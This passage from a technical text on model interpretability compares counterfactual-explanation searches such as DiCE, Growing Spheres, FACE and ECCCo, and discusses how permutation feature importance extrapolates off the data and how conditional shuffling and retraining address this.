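Here K is a k-by-k matrix with entries 1/(1 + d(ci, cj)). Its determinant is near zero if two of the counterfactuals nearly coincide and larger if they are spread out, so subtracting it favors varied counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues set λ1 to 0.5 and λ2 to 1. Their loss falls to zero once the output is safely past the classifier's threshold, so it stops pushing a loan applicant's income toward an extreme.

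DiCE runs for up to 5,000 steps from random starting points, so a set of four counterfactuals can take 20,000 queries. Many of these queries use inputs that could not occur in the data. DiCE treats a category such as marital status as a group of numbers between 0 and 1, so during the search the model may receive an input with 0.6 for married and 0.4 for single. DiCE picks the category with the largest number only at the end. It can then undo small changes, one feature at a time, as long as the class stays the same.

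Growing Spheres, from Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, needs neither gradients nor data. It works as follows:

1. Draw n random points, evenly spread, from a small ball around the explained input, and run the model on them.
2. If any of them falls in another class, halve the radius and start again, so as not to miss a closer boundary.
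3. Once the ball is free of such points, sample from a thin shell around it, then from the next shell out, until a point falls in another class.
4. Take the closest such point and reset its features to their original values, smallest change first, stopping before the class would change back.

Laugel and colleagues used Growing Spheres to explain a model that predicted from 58 features whether a news article would be popular. They drew 10,000 points per shell, and each point differed from the article on practically every feature. The explanation for one unpopular article changed only two features, both measures of how often people had shared related material. Without data, Growing Spheres cannot check whether a point is realistic. Laugel and colleagues accept this because they want to describe the classifier, even if the generated points are absurd.

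FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) moves only through real data. Poyiadzi and colleagues build a network in which every training row is a node and links connect rows that are close together. In the version based on a density estimate p̂, the length of a link between rows xi and xj is

w(p̂((xi + xj)/2)) · ‖xi − xj‖, with w(z) = −log z in their experiments

A link through a sparsely populated region is therefore long even if the two rows are near each other. A standard algorithm finds the shortest path from the input being explained to a row that the model places in the desired class with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region. An analyst can also delete links, such as those between people of different sexes, so that no path requires an impossible change.

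| Search | What the model receives | What the search needs | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (Wachter, DiCE) | Points between a random start and the answer | Gradients | The end point, or a set of them |
| Growing Spheres | Thousands of random points per shell | Outputs | The closest point in another class, simplified |
| FACE | Rows of data | Outputs and data | One row of data |

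FACE evaluates the density estimate at the midpoints of links but never sends those midpoints to the model. It is the only one of these searches that makes no out-of-distribution queries, assuming the rows themselves are sound.

This restriction has drawbacks. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that one common implementation of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of rows. A table of 30,000 people would require storing 900 million entries, so the paper's experiments use only a fraction of the data. FACE also often finds nothing. On a data set of credit card defaults, *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that FACE succeeded in 45% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and DiCE in 99% to 100%. FACE's routes were about 4 to 6 units long, compared with 20 to 35 for DiCE, but the comparison is uneven because FACE may have succeeded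 mainly in the easy cases and DiCE is designed to spread its answers out.

*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes a later method that loosens the restriction to existing rows. It uses a continuous path, and the penalty at each point is the negative log-likelihood under a model of the data.

### Why a close answer can be out of distribution

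Distance measures how much each feature changes, not whether the new values can occur together. Mothilal and colleagues used DiCE on census data to explain why a model predicted a low income for a 22-year-old woman who had finished high school and worked in a service job. One counterfactual gave her a professional degree, a husband and a 57-hour working week, but left her age at 22. Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals for the census data changed a person's education, and more than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues removed such cases afterwards with hand-written rules.

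Limiting each feature to the range seen in training, as Wachter and colleagues did in a second example about diabetes, rules out a GPA of −1.6 but still allows a 22-year-old with a professional degree. They deliberately treat the features as independent because one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find mistakes in their records, and mistakes in different fields may well be independent. This defence is reasonable for finding mistakes, but not for advising people on what to change.

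The two-model example shows how the nearest answer depends on behaviour that no data could reveal. As before, the two features are equal in all the data, A returns x1, and B adds any excess of |x1 − x2| over 0.1. Take (0.4, 0.4) as the explained input, 0.6 as the target output and the sum of absolute changes as the distance. (Both features have the same median absolute deviation, 0.25, so scaling would multiply every distance by four and leave the order unchanged.)

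For model A, the nearest counterfactual is (0.6, 0.4), at a distance of 0.2. For model B, it is (0.55, 0.4), at a distance of 0.15, because its extra term adds the missing 0.05. Both points are out of distribution. The nearest counterfactual that real data could contain is (0.6, 0.6) for both models, at a distance of 0.4. Putting more weight on closeness would favour the two out-of-distribution points even more.

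The three kinds of search give different results here. For Growing Spheres and FACE, count any output of at least 0.6 as the desired class:

| Search | Answer for A | Answer for B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, summed absolute distance | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.55, 0.4) |
| Growing Spheres, which uses straight-line distance | about (0.6, 0.4) | about (0.52, 0.34) |
| FACE | about (0.6, 0.6) | about (0.6, 0.6) |

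Model B also reaches 0.6 at (0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.7), where only x2 has changed. A diverse set of counterfactuals could include these points and suggest that x2 matters by itself. Model A does not use x2, so changing x2 alone has no effect on its output. FACE completely hides the difference between the models, and its counterfactual for A changes x2 anyway.

### The relation to adversarial examples

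An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Wachter and colleagues call it "a counterfactual by a different name", because both come from searching for a small change that alters the output. They add that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that counterfactuals for images will not be reliable explanations until researchers can describe that space better.

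Freiesleben agrees that the same optimization problem produces both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but argues that they differ because an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A classifier that is right about every input that has a right answer would still have counterfactuals, such as the 9 that most resembles a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples. Freiesleben's second, less important difference is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example can be a little farther away and still work.

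Under Freiesleben's definitions, an input without a true label cannot be adversarial. For example, the data don't determine the right output at the point (0.55, 0.4), so B's answer is a counterfactual that is neither right nor wrong.

The same objective nevertheless gives mostly sensible answers for tables and mostly adversarial ones for images. Freiesleben's explanation is that training images fill very little of the space of possible images, and images from different classes are far apart. A search for an image close to a given photograph but in another class will therefore probably end in a region without training data, where the model is unreliable. Tables have fewer features and simpler relations between them, and distance measures that favour changing only a few features often leave those relations intact. Freiesleben suspects that the distance measures used for images also contribute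 to the problem, but treats this as an open empirical question.

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One account that Freiesleben reviews attributes them to patterns in the training data that predict the class well but that people don't use. If that is right, some adversarial changes are more than errors of extrapolation, because they reveal what the model learned from its data.

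### Counterfactuals without a path to real data

A counterfactual may also lie in a small, isolated region that the model assigns to the desired class but that contains no training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training row of the same class and the model predicts that class all along the path. In practice, they look for a chain of sampled points, all in the desired class, each within a small distance ε of the next.

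The test for a given input first finds the nearest correctly classified training row of the other class, then samples points evenly from the ball around the input that reaches that row. It groups the points that fall in the other class into connected clusters and checks which clusters connect to a training row, searching farther out where necessary. Counterfactuals in a cluster that never connects to a training row are unjustified.

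They then selected inputs for which such pockets made up more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals, and ran three search methods on them: Growing Spheres, HCLS and LORE. HCLS looks for the most confident prediction within a fixed distance. They adapted LORE to return examples instead of rules.

| Data and model | Inputs with a pocket nearby | Justified answers, HCLS | Justified answers, Growing Spheres | Justified answers, LORE |
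|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Criminal recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The two Boston housing rows use the same data, so much of the risk comes from the model itself. Pockets were common in the recidivism data, but the search methods seldom ended up in them. The percentages on the right come from the most vulnerable inputs, so the failure rate over all inputs would probably be lower. These data sets all have few features, and Laugel and colleagues left high-dimensional data to later work.

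Being justified is a weaker property than being in distribution. Laugel and colleagues note that a logistic regression never has unjustified counterfactuals, because each of its classes is a single connected region, but it can have unrealistic ones. Model B's answer (0.55, 0.4) also passes the test, because one can raise x1 to 0.7 and then x2 to 0.7 without the output falling below 0.6, and (0.7, 0.7) is a possible training row. The test only detects parts of a decision region that are disconnected from the training data, so it misses a region that extends continuously from the data into empty space.

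### Adding a constraint for plausibility

Many later methods require the input they return to be plausible, meaning it could have come from the real distribution of the desired class. One approach constrains the search with an estimate of the data's density. *CounterFlow* (2026), a method for images, states the problem as finding the closest input that the classifier puts in the target class and whose density under that class is at least some threshold ε. *P²CE* (2026), a method for tables, checks each input that gives the desired output with an isolation forest, an outlier detector made of many decision trees. If the input is an outlier, the search can continue in the same direction, since a larger change sometimes leads back into the data. In the two-model example, (0.6, 0.4) would fail such a check, and increasing x2 by another 0.2 would bring it to (0.6, 0.6).

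A second approach searches a compressed representation of the data instead of the features. REVISE (Joshi et al., 2019) first trains a variational autoencoder on the data, then adjusts the autoencoder's code and sends the reconstructed input to the model. If the autoencoder has learned the data well, almost every code produces a realistic input, so the queries made during the search also become more realistic, which a density check on the final answer would not achieve.

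For images, diffusion models now often play this role, much as generative models do when activation maximization draws a picture for a unit. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports results for altering portraits until a classifier changes its prediction of the person's age. FID, used earlier for LIME, measures the distance between real and altered pictures, and lower values are better. DiME, which uses a diffusion model, changed the classifier's prediction in 94.55% of cases with an FID of 17.8. Two earlier methods, STEEX and DiVE, have FIDs of 26.8 and 107.5, but these come from their original papers, not the same test run.

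FID gives overly good scores to methods that hardly change the picture, because each altered portrait resembles its own original. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes a corrected version, sFID, which splits the pictures into two halves and compares the altered pictures in one half with the real ones in the other. DiME's score rises from 17.8 with FID to 26.54 with sFID.

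Even with a diffusion model, pushing harder to change the output can make the image less realistic. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) tested an existing diffusion method, L-DVCE, at increasing strength. When the strength was high enough to change the class of every picture, the sFID rose above 24 (lower is better), and faces meant to smile acquired glowing teeth.

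### When the generator supplies the realism

A plausible counterfactual may reflect the generator more than the model. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network to recognize handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned a picture almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Another method returned something that looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more convincing 7. The network classified all three as a 7 with high probability. The convincing shape came from REVISE's autoencoder, but a user who saw only that picture might conclude that the network had learned what a 7 looks like.

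Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for that class. To approximate the learned distribution, they generate samples by starting from random inputs and repeatedly moving them towards a higher score for the class, adding a little noise at each step. They measure unfaithfulness as the counterfactual's average distance to these samples, and implausibility as its average distance to real examples of the class.

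Their own method, ECCCo, needs no separate generator. It minimizes

classification loss + λ1 · distance + λ2 · energy + λ3 · uncertainty

The energy is the negative of the model's raw score for the target class, so lowering it moves the input towards what is typical of that class according to the model. The uncertainty term uses conformal prediction, which returns the set of labels that are plausible for an input given the model's output, and penalizes inputs for which this set is large.

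The comparison of the methods used California housing data, with an ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of joint energy models. Joint energy models learn to generate examples of each class as well as to classify them. Lower values are better throughout.

| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
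| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

With ordinary networks, REVISE halved the implausibility but barely changed the unfaithfulness, which is consistent with the objection. ECCCo's counterfactuals were less plausible than those of the simplest method, and Altmeyer and colleagues think this accurately reflects what these networhave learned. With joint energy models, REVISE and ECCCo did about equally well on both measures. So using a generator does little harm when the model itself has learned a realistic picture of the data.

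The evidence that ECCCo is more faithful is weaker than it looks in the table. ECCCo lowers the same energy that guides the samples used to measure unfaithfulness, so it has an advantage on that measure. The differences on the handwritten digits were also tiny. With a simple network, ECCCo scored 0.243, Wachter 0.247 and REVISE 0.248. A critic could also reject this definition of faithfulness, because a classifier trained only to separate classes doesn't have to learn what typical members look like, and every valid counterfactual is already true of the function f. Which standard matters more depends partly on what the explanation is for.

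If a model has learned an unrealistic representation of a class, another option is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses counterfactuals during training so that the finished model yields more plausible ones. Implausibility fell by almost 60% on an artificial data set, by about 10% on three real tabular data sets and by about 6% on handwritten digits. There was no significant effect on two other tabular data sets.

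### Measuring validity and plausibility together

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired output. Until recently, studies that scored both validity and plausibility often used different data, models and definitions, so their results were hard to compare. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on 18 data sets using one procedure. They scored plausibility by the log-likelihood of each counterfactual under a normalizing flow, fitted to the data after they labelled each row with the classifier's prediction. Most of the methods that explain single inputs achieved perfect validity, so plausibility scores distinguish these methods better than validity scores do.

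*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) found that Wachter's method often failed to produce a valid counterfactual on a data set called Power. Methods that optimize for plausibility produced consistently plausible counterfactuals on both data sets in the study. Counterfactuals from the other four methods were less plausible on both, and much less plausible on Power.

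Plausible answers also tend to be farther from the original input. *PAR* (2026) often found this trade-off when it tested its own method and several others on census and credit data. It also appears in the two-model example, where the distances are 0.15 or 0.2 off the data and 0.4 on it. PAR's scores are not strictly comparable with those of the other methods, because PAR works with binned features and uses its own classifier and density model for them.

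For images, researchers have tried to measure whether a change is meaningful as well as realistic. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) proposes measuring this with the non-adversarial rate. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) applies it as the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the prediction of a second, retrained classifier. An adversarial change that exploits one network's particular weights should fail this test, but so would a counterfactual that accurately shows a quirk only the explained model has. Model B's counterfactual (0.55, 0.4) would fail because model A's output there is only 0.55, while (0.6, 0.6) would pass even though it reveals nothing specific to B.

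*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) points out that some meaningful cases are rare and that historical data may contain few members of some groups. A search that uses density scores to avoid sparse regions may also miss a realistic option for an applicant from such a group because the bank has seldom lent to anyone similar.

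## How permutation feature importance shuffles one column of the data

Permutation feature importance scores features over a whole data set, unlike LIME and counterfactual search. Each of its queries is a real row with one value replaced by a value from another real row.

### Breiman's procedure

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the score for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether age is above 40. For each row, it predicts the average target, or the most common class, of the training rows in the same group, called a leaf. Each tree in the forest is grown on a random sample of the training rows. The rows left out of that sample, called out-of-bag rows, serve as test data for the tree.

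To score a feature, Breiman's procedure takes these steps:

1. After growing each tree, shuffle the feature's values among the tree's out-of-bag rows.
2. Run the shuffled rows down the tree and save the predicted classes.
3. When the forest is complete, give each row the class that received the most out-of-bag votes, and count the errors.
4. Report the percentage by which the error rate exceeds the rate with the feature intact.

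The same idea works for any model f. For N rows xi with correct answers yi, the score of feature j is

VIj = (1/N) · Σ [L(yi, f(xi with its j-th value shuffled)) − L(yi, f(xi))]

where L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer.

In one of Breiman's examples, a random forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A forest that used only this vote had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as one that used all 16, so the vote with the high importance score was the most useful feature.

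The scores were less helpful for data on diabetes. Feature 2 ranked first and feature 8 second. A forest that used only feature 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding feature 8 reduced this only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked feature 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman, who called the approach "only a beginning", explained this with the example of two identical features. A forest uses each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, even though the second adds nothing once the first is available.

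### Labels, rows and repeats

The formula requires the correct answer, or label, for every row unless the model predicts perfectly and the loss is squared error. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that under those conditions the score equals the average squared change in the prediction, which requires no labels to compute.

The analyst also has to choose which rows to shuffle. Training rows are convenient, but a model may have memorized noise in them, including noise in useless features. Its error on those rows is then too low, and shuffling a useless feature raises it. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) gives this as a reason to use out-of-bag rows. Models other than forests usually have no out-of-bag rows, so the analyst has to set aside a test set or measure error on the training rows.

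The score from a single shuffle also depends on chance, so Burk and colleagues recommend averaging over several shuffles. Repeated shuffles show how precisely the analyst has measured a feature's importance to one trained model, but not whether the same algorithm would rely on the same features if trained on a different sample. To find out, the analyst has to retrain the model on resampled data. Burk and colleagues' software warns users who compute a confidence interval from fewer than 10 resamples.

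### When shuffled rows are realistic

A shuffled row combines the value of feature j from one real row with the remaining values from another. Its distribution is therefore P(Xj) · P(X−j). If feature j is independent of all the others, this product equals the joint distribution P(Xj, X−j), and the shuffled rows are as realistic as the originals. Otherwise, the two distributions differ, and some of the queries fall where data are rare or absent.

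Features computed from each other are an extreme case. The models in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) analyse images from gamma-ray telescopes. Their features include size, width, length and a density defined as log10(size / (width × length)). An image with size 10,000, width 10 and length 100 has a density of 1. If shuffling changes the width to 1, the row keeps a density of 1 when it should be 2, a combination no telescope could record.

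*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) compares shuffling to a statistical permutation test. Shuffling a feature should leave the accuracy unchanged if the feature is independent of both the target and the other features. A high score could therefore mean that the feature is related to the target, the other features, or both. Debeer and Strobl cite simulations in which highly correlated features received positive scores even though no feature was related to the target.

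### A simulation with known coefficients

On real data, nobody knows the right importance scores. Hooker and Mentch therefore generated data from a formula:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

All ten features are uniform on [0,1], and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent in one version, while x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 in the other. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 rows and trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden nodes and a linear regression on them. They repeated this 50 times and ranked the features by their scores.

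With independent features, linear regressions, forests and networks all ranked the features by their coefficients, with x1 to x5 tied. When x1 and x2 were correlated, the linear regressions kept this order, but forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient. They often ranked x1 and x2 above x9 as well, although x9 has a larger coefficient (1.2).

More data only partly corrected the ranking. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even a weak correlation between x1 and x2 pushed them above x3, x4 and x5. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong. Counting from the least important feature, the average rank of x1 and x2 should have been 4, because they now shared places 3 to 5 with x8.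 Under strong correlation, their average rank fell as the sample grew but never went below 5.

Linear regression escapes the problem because its formula is the same everywhere. Changing xj changes the prediction by βj times the change, whatever values the other features have. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected score per row is

2 · βj² · variance of feature j

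This expression does not include the correlation. A uniform feature has a variance of 1/12, so a feature with a coefficient of 1 scores 0.167 and x9 scores 0.24. The linear model extrapolates as much as the others, but it extends a straight line, which is correct in this simulation.

### What forests return away from the data

Hooker and Mentch examined the predictions themselves in a smaller example, where the target is x1 plus a little noise, x2 has no effect, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The 200 training points lie close to the diagonal of the unit square, but shuffling one feature spreads the queries over the whole square.

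A tree predicts the average target of the training rows in one leaf. A leaf that covers an empty corner must also extend to a region with data. For the query (0.9, 0.1), the right answer is 0.9. In some trees, the leaf extends upwards to training points near (0.9, 0.9), and the tree returns about 0.9. In others, it extends sideways to points near (0.1, 0.1), and the tree returns about 0.1. If a quarter of the trees do the latter, the forest returns about 0.7. Changing x2 from 0.9 to 0.1 then lowers the prediction by 0.2, which raises the score of x2 even though x2 has no effect on the target.

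This explains why an irrelevant feature gets credit, but not why x1 and x2 both score too high when they matter equally. Hooker and Mentch add that forests tend to flatten a trend near the ends of a feature's range because they average over neighbours. When two features rise together, their joint signal is stronger, so the trees split on them more often and flatten the trend less.

Strobl and colleagues found another cause in how trees choose their splits. They simulated twelve features, the first four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Feature x4 had a coefficient of zero, and the independent feature x5 had a coefficient of −5. When trees could choose among several features for their first split, they chose x4 more often than x5. The first split depends only on how well a single feature predicts the target, and x4 predicts it well because it is correlated with x1 and x2. Part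 of x4's high score is therefore accurate, since the forest does use x4. The score is misleading only if the reader takes it to measure what determines the target.

### What networks return away from the data

Neural networks fail differently, because each one continues the trend in its own way where there are no data to constrain it. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the data of the smaller example and compared their predictions at each point of the square. The networks agreed near the diagonal, but the standard deviation of their predictions grew sharply away from it. With squared error, a deviation in either direction raises the loss, so these differences increase the importance score on average instead of cancelling out.

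How much a network inflates the scores seems to depend on how it was trained. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software. Their forests again gave x1 and x2 higher scores when they were correlated, but their networks gave scores close to those for independent features. These networks had an average squared error of about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so they had learned the formula almost perfectly. The forests had an error of 0.12.

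The two teams also judge the scores by different standards. Hooker and Mentch compare them with the coefficients, so the right score for x1 is 0.167 whatever the correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues compare them with what the true formula would give under conditional sampling, which is 0.033 for x1 at a correlation of 0.9. Their networks' scores were right by the first standard but about five times too high by the second.

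### The two-model example

Comparing models A and B shows how much of a feature's importance score can come from a model's behaviour on inputs unlike any in the data. Model A returns x1, and model B returns x1 plus any amount by which |x1 − x2| exceeds 0.1. The two features are equal in every row, and both models predict every row perfectly, so their errors are zero before shuffling.

If shuffling turns the row (0.9, 0.9) into (0.9, 0.1), A still returns 0.9 and its error stays at zero. B returns 1.6, and its squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the scores are:

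| Shuffled column | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.167 | 0.276 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.109 |

For x2 in model B, the difference t between the two features has density 2(1 − t), and the score is the integral of (t − 0.1)² · 2(1 − t) from 0.1 to 1, which is 0.109. By this measure, x2 is about two thirds as important to B as x1 is to A, even though B's use of x2 doesn't change its prediction on any real row.

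### Shuffling within groups

Strobl and colleagues proposed the first widely used remedy, conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among rows that are similar in other respects. In a table of schoolchildren, the analyst would exchange heights only between children of about the same age. For a random forest, the procedure is as follows:

1. For the feature to be scored, select the other features that have a strong enough statistical association with it.
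2. In each tree, collect all the values at which the tree splits on the selected features, and use them to divide the whole input space into a grid.
3. Shuffle the feature's out-of-bag values within each cell of the grid.
4. Compute the rise in error and average it over the trees.

The analyst does not have to invent groups because they come from the tree's own splits, and those splits do not depend on the out-of-bag rows used for the score. Debeer and Strobl later wrote a faster and more stable implementation and made the threshold in step 1 adjustable. If the threshold is so strict that no features pass, the procedure becomes ordinary shuffling.

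The grid works best when a feature depends on few others. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that when many features are selected, the cells have to be large to contain enough rows to shuffle. Shuffling within large cells brings back the unrealistic combinations.

### Shuffling what the other features cannot predict

A second kind of conditional permutation uses regression instead of groups. The analyst trains an extra model to predict feature j from the other features, then splits each value of feature j into the prediction and a residual, the part that the extra model misses. The analyst shuffles only the residuals. If a 7-year-old is 10 centimetres taller than predicted, those 10 centimetres might be added to a 15-year-old's predicted height, which gives a tall 15-year-old.

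Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, prove that this produces the correct conditional distribution, given enough data, if

Xj = ν(X−j) + ε

where ν is some function of the other features and the residual ε is independent of them. Features that jointly follow a normal distribution meet this condition. Heights might not, because they vary more among teenagers than among small children.

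Reyero Lobo and colleagues also show that the method tolerates some errors. If a feature adds nothing to what the others reveal about the target, its score still goes to zero as long as either the main model has learned to ignore the feature or the shuffled values are realistic. The model can therefore be poor if the shuffled values are realistic, and the values can be unrealistic if the model ignores the feature. This helps identify useless features, but it does not guarantee that the scores of useful ones are the right size. Testing whether a score is significant is harder still. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that standard t-tests are invalid for this because the variance of the score vanishes for features that add nothing.

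Borgonovo and colleagues combine residual shuffling with the conversion to a normal scale described earlier. They proceed in five steps:

1. Replace each value by the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, so that the median becomes 0 and the 84th percentile becomes about 1.
2. Predict the converted feature from the other converted features with a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals.
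4. Add the shuffled residuals to the predictions.
5. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The method changes only a value's percentile, so new values stay within the range of the data. In the ten-feature simulation with a correlation of 0.9, if a row's x2 is at its median of 0.5, about two thirds of the new values for x1 lie between 0.33 and 0.67. Under free shuffling, one third of them do.

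Another way to generate new values is to use knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that an algorithm builds without using the target. Swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The analyst replaces the real column with its knockoff and measures the rise in error. Knockoffs come from methods for selecting features with a controlled rate of false discoveries. Borgonovo and colleagues generate them after the same conversion to a normal scale. According to Burk and colleagues, few knockoff implementations can handle tables that mix numbers and categories.

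### Training another model

The analyst can also remove a feature and retrain, as in leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). This method measures the full model's error, trains a new model without feature j, and reports how much higher the new model's error is. In a variant, the analyst keeps the column in the data but shuffles it before training the new model. Both models then have the same number of features, which makes the comparison fairer, and the new model learns to ignore the shuffled column.

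Neither version needs out-of-distribution queries, because the new model either never receives the feature or was trained on the shuffled combinations. However, the score now measures what the learning algorithm can achieve with and without the feature, rather than the original model alone, so it may be of little use to someone auditing a model already deployed.

Retraining takes a lot of computation when there are many features or the model is large. It also adds noise, because two training runs can end with different errors for reasons unrelated to the missing feature. Conditional permutation needs an extra model too, but predicting one feature from the others is often a simpler task. The full title of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, which Hooker, Mentch and Siyu Zhou published in 2021, includes the phrase "there is no free variable importance", which refers to the need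 for an extra model.

Hooker and Mentch tried four alternatives on their ten-feature simulation: conditional sampling, dropping a feature and retraining, shuffling and retraining, and conditional sampling followed by retraining. All four produced the same ranking, apart from random variation, for forests, networks and linear models. Theory supports this result. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) show that with squared error, the score from retraining without feature j and half the score from sampling it conditionally both estimate the part of the target's predictable variation that only feature j can account for.

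Retraining the model after shuffling a feature can change which features an analyst decides to keep. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important under plain shuffling but quite low after retraining, probably because a retrained forest can recover much of the temperature information from features such as the season. An analyst who kept only the features with the highest plain shuffling scores might have kept temperature instead of year, which mattered more after retraining.

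### House prices in Boston

Borgonovo and colleagues compared plain and restricted shuffling on a standard data set of house prices in the Boston area, with 506 rows and 13 features. They trained a neural network, a random forest and a linear regression that included the products of all pairs of features.

| Model | Feature | Plain shuffling | Residuals on a normal scale | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
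| Linear with products | Land zoned for large lots | about 220 | 0.72 | 54 |
| Linear with products | Crime rate | about 95 | 0.65 | lower than plain |
| Network | Access to highways | about 4 times the residual score | baseline | lower than plain |

The scores are in squared units of the house price. Guessing the average price for every house would give a mean squared error of about 84, the variance of the price, so shuffling the zoning column made the linear model far less accurate than guessing the average. With the residual method, the zoning feature dropped from first to near the bottom of the ranking, and highway access and the property tax rate became the most important features.

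Unlike the linear regressions in the simulation, this linear model was not safe because it included products of features, which make the effect of one feature depend on the values of others. Large terms can cancel on real rows but not on unrealistic ones. When Borgonovo and colleagues computed Shapley values for the same model, which also requires mixing values from different rows, one query returned a price of about −1,000 for a house worth 8.8. Ordinary testing did not reveal this problem, since the linear model explained about 92% of the variation in prices on test data, more than either of the other models.

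Borgonovo and colleagues state that extrapolation had a low impact on the network, but they also report that the network's plain score for highway access was about 300% higher than the residual score and about 200% higher than the knockoff score. These statements can both be true if the first refers to the ranking of the features. All the methods ranked highway access and tax first, followed by the number of rooms and the share of poorer residents. An analyst who needs only the ranking could use the plain scores for this network, but the sizes of those scores would be misleading.

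The forest changed least. Its predictions are averages of real prices, so it can't return −1,000 for any input. But in the ten-feature simulation, forests overrated the correlated pair most consistently. A limited range of outputs prevents extreme scores, but not smaller errors that change the ranking.

The two restricted methods also give different scores, although both are meant to keep the rows realistic. For the zoning feature, the knockoff score is 75 times the residual score. The proofs for both methods cover only the Gaussian copula. Nearly three quarters of the rows have a zoning value of zero, which fits badly with a smooth normal scale and may explain some of the gap. A conditional permutation score therefore depends on the sampling method as well as on the model.

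### Scores that are too low

The fall from 220 to 0.72 cannot all be a correction of errors, because conditional methods also change a feature less. If the other features almost determine its value, the new value is close to the old one, and the model's output barely changes even if the model relies heavily on the feature. Zhu and Apley consider this underestimation of importance as serious as extrapolation.

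Their example is a linear model, β1·X1 + β2·X2 + β3·X3, in which every feature has a variance of 1, X1 and X2 have a correlation of ρ, and X3 is independent. Up to a constant factor, the conditional score of X1 is

β1² · (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of β1² remains. If β1 is 1 and β3 is 0.5, X1 scores 0.19 and X3 scores 0.25, so X3 ranks higher despite having half the coefficient. The same happens in the ten-feature simulation, where Borgonovo and colleagues calculate a conditional score of 0.033 for x1, which has a coefficient of 1, and 0.044 for x7, which has a coefficient of 0.5.

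This problem is most severe in the two-model example, where each feature completely determines the other. The conditional scores of both features are therefore zero in both models, even though model A depends only on x1. Retraining also gives zero for both features, because a new model can predict the target perfectly from whichever one remains.

Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this effect. For linear models, the analyst can correct it by dividing the score by the share of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. For other models, they suggest removing correlated features together and retraining. In the two-model example, removing both features would raise the squared error from zero to 0.083, the variance of the target. That increase shows that the pair matters, but not which of the two features the model uses.

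Zhu and Apley propose scores based on accumulated local effects (ALE) instead. The simplest version works like this:

1. Divide the range of feature j into narrow intervals.
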